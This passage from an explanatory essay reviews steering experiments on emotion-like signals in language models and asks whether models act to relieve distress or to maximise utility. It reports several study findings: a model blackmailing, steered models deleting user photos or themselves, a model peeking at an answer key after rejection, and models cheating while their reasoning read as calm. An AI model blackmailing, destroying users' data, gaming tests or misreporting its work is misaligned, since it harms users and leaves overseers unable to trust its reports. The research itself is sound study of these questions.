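In the same study, another pattern predicted, by the end of the model's reasoning, whether it was about to blackmail. Removing this pattern reduced blackmail to zero, but only because the model wrote gibberish, so researchers should read the outputs as well as count them. Adding or subtracting the pattern hardly changed the blackmail rate. A signal that predicts a choice may therefore be useless for controlling it, at least with these methods.

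In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) used a wider range of controls. They found a pattern associated with pain in 25 models and added it to one of them, Qwen 2.5 32B, which they had first trained not to automatically deny having inner states. The model then chose between two buttons, and the table shows how often it chose the destructive one.

| Choice | Unsteered | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
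|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the model itself, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |

In a further check, at most five of 100 random patterns matched the effect of pain on any of four such choices. Steering also barely changed the model's accuracy on factual questions. The effect is therefore fairly specific, although sadness matched much of it when the alternative was to do nothing.

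These choices are hard to describe as maximising anything the model values. When asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model named the destructive one for both on 52% of prompts, and it never called that button better and the harmless one worse. The destructive button also offered no relief. The pain pattern changed what the model did without giving it a recognisable goal, so neither the utility-maximising nor the discomfort-driven account fits well.

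Steering may also produce states that models rarely enter by themselves. When users gaslit, insulted or dismissed the same model without steering, the pain pattern became more active, but the model chose the destructive button in none of 560 first choices. Jhaveri and colleagues, however, found that just rejecting the answers of Gemma 3 27B, without steering, raised its expressed frustration and made it look at an answer key more often, by 38 percentage points.

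However, repeated rejection gives a model information as well as frustrating it. Suppose an honest answer is worth 10 if accepted and 0 if rejected, while a cheat is always worth 4. A maximiser that expects a 60% chance of acceptance will answer honestly, because the expected value of honesty is 6. If rejection lowers its estimate to 20%, that value falls to 2 and it will cheat. Jhaveri and colleagues partly address this by giving the same history of rejection to the original model and to one they had trained to be less frustrated. The trained model broke rules less often, which favours their explanation, though the training could also have changed how the model estimated its chances.

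### Whether models work for relief

Berg and Kaiser tried something like the switch-off test on OLMo-2-32B, a model whose internal numbers are public. They added a pattern built from passages about contentment, relief and similar states, or its reverse, and gave the model a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" from its next response. The model could learn what the adjustment did only by observing its own writing.

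The model used the tool on about 35% of turns when the steering was strongly negative and 21% when the negative steering was half as strong, but on only 4–5% when the steering was positive and about 7% when the pattern was random. In the first round after the exposure, with no steering active, it could also switch the adjustment on. It did so in 13.5% of conversations after positive steering and 10% after no steering, a difference that could easily be chance.

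This is the best evidence so far that a language model acts more like a system avoiding something bad than one seeking something good. But the model removed the negative pattern on only about a third of turns, and it may have been correcting its writing rather than relieving an unpleasant state. Negative steering makes an assistant's text gloomy, which training has presumably discouraged, while positive steering keeps the text close to its usual style, so there would be less to correct. Researchers could test this with a pattern that makes the writing inappropriate but not unpleasant, such as one that turns every reply into legal jargon. If the model removed that pattern as often as the negative one, relief would not be needed to explain the result.

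Tagliabue and colleagues found no sign of relief-seeking. When one button was described as relieving the model's pain and the other did nothing, the steered model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% unsteered and 81% under random patterns. They also gave an unexplained reset tool to models without the extra training, and again found no relief-seeking at the strength used in their main experiment. The two studies used different models and patterns, so both results may be correct. Together they don't support a general claim that language models try to escape distress-like states.

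Berg and Kaiser's main experiment shows how such a signal can affect a later choice. A model first wrote about two meaningless "zones" without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had it process the same text again, adding the positive or negative pattern only during the passages about one zone, and turned the steering off before the model chose between the zones. In five of seven models, positive steering made that zone more attractive and negative steering made it less so, although the text was the same. Random patterns and patterns for contrasts such as indoors and outdoors had smaller effects.

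However, the models didn't treat the signal as a record of their own discomfort. In three models, steering passages about a visitor called Maya changed the model's choice almost exactly as much as steering passages about its own visits. Steering also changed which zone a model predicted a third person would choose, even though that person had visited neither zone. The signal seems to have become a property of the place, regardless of who visited it.

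Ending a conversation is the closest a chatbot usually comes to leaving a task. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports a zero point between good and bad experiences, and says that models try to end the bad ones when they can. Creative work scores 1.32 on the paper's scale, tedious tasks −0.33 and attempts to get around a model's safety rules −1.63. A model that ends the last kind of conversation may simply be refusing, as companies train models to do.

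Conversations with a user in crisis would be a better test, because they score −1.34 but training should encourage the model to stay and help. If models often ended those conversations too, relief would be a more plausible explanation. If they stayed, the conversations could still be bad for them, just as a nurse may have good reasons to stay with a distressed patient even when it is hard on the nurse.

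### What the signals stand for

An emotion vector might represent an emotion, a kind of situation or just the words people use for both. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested the last possibility with word vectors, which assign each word a fixed set of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Averaging these numbers over a passage was enough to identify emotions in passages on new topics, even when the passages never named the emotions. Reading an emotion from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary.

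Tagliabue and colleagues ran a similar check with word vectors. These also separated painful sentences from the controls, but they didn't reproduce the main contrast in the language models, where the pain pattern responded to harm aimed at the model and not to a user's suffering. Steering provides further evidence because it shows that the pattern can change what a model does, as well as being readable by an observer.

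Even then, the pattern may represent the model's situation rather than an emotion. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that desperation vectors may track a model's place in a task, such as having no options left, because people describe such situations in emotional language. The evidence comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. Its desperation signal rose while the model was failing at a task and fell when it found a way forward, even if that meant cheating. In one case, the signals for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.

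Peiris thinks a change of situation explains the drop in the signal more simply than an emotion does, but the wrong proof is only weak evidence against an emotion. People feel relieved when they believe they have solved a problem, even if they haven't. Hunger neurons also stop firing when food appears, before the animal has eaten. A signal that drops when success looks likely is therefore compatible with a drive that responds to predictions.

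Another of Peiris's findings is a bigger problem for the discomfort-driven model. In tests of destructive actions, steering with positive emotions made Claude Mythos Preview more destructive, and steering with negative ones made it less so. A "perfectionist" vector, which represents a character trait, reduced destructive behaviour just as "paranoia" did. If negative emotion drives cheating in one task and prevents destruction in another, then models do not, as a general rule, act badly to relieve distress. Peiris proposes checking whether emotion vectors respond at all in episodes where the model concealed what it had done.

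Some signals inside artificial agents may be closer to a measure of success than to an emotion. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* trained models in a maze with no emotional content and compared their activations on rewarded and punished paths. The pattern for punishment matched negative emotion concepts and made the models describe themselves more negatively. The paper interprets it as an estimate of how badly the system is doing relative to its goals. A discomfort-driven agent could treat such an estimate as a deficit to reduce, but a utility maximiser also needs to estimate how well each course of action is going. Finding the estimate therefore doesn't show whether the system is reducing discomfort or maximising utility.

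The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object to calling any of this functional emotion. In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and they think Anthropic showed only that emotion concepts alter a model's output. They seem right about what the study measured. But a language model adjusts how much weight it gives each earlier word as it processes text, so researchers could test whether steering it towards fear concentrates that weight on fewer words. In any case, the discomfort rule doesn't require emotions in this fuller sense.

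None of these experiments shows that a model feels discomfort, and Sofroniew and colleagues state that their findings don't imply subjective experience. They also found that emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the text at that point, including a fictional character's, and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of the model's own state. The same vector can therefore be active when a character in a story is desperate and when the assistant seems desperate.

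The models' own statements also don't show whether they feel discomfort. In one turn, OLMo-2-32B wrote that it had no personal experiences and also used the tool to remove negative steering. Training can teach a model to make or avoid statements about its experiences, so they are weak evidence either way. Researchers can establish a causal effect on choice with dose and control conditions, but establishing felt discomfort would require a further argument about which kinds of system can feel.

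### How to describe an AI system carefully

Suppose a warehouse robot always returns to its charger when its battery falls to 20%. If every job uses 5%, we could describe the robot as relieving a deficit or as maximising the number of jobs it completes. But if a job needs 30% and the battery is at 25%, a robot that only follows the threshold will set off and stall, while one that looks ahead will charge first. Anyone who describes the robot from small jobs alone should therefore say so, because a manager can't use that description to predict what the robot will do on the large one.

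For a language model, the range of situations includes the model version, the wording of the questions and the earlier conversation. Anthropic's 22% blackmail rate came from an unreleased version in invented scenarios, and the released model rarely behaves that way. Quoting the figure as a fact about Claude in general would mislead Claude's users.

Researchers who claim that a system maximises utility should also state which utility functions they allowed. They should say whether the function could depend only on outcomes or also on how often a user had rejected the system's work, and whether they fixed it before seeing the system's choices. If they report how restrictive the function is, or test its predictions on new questions, readers can judge whether the fit could have failed.

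Evidence about mechanism needs similar detail. For the robot, an engineer can point to the line of code that contains the threshold. For a language model, a researcher should say whether the signal arose naturally or through steering, how strong it was, which random and emotional patterns served as controls, and whether the model still wrote sensibly. The researcher should also say what they measured. A company's claim that its model is calm may rest only on the model's wording, and some of Anthropic's steered models cheated while their written reasoning remained composed.
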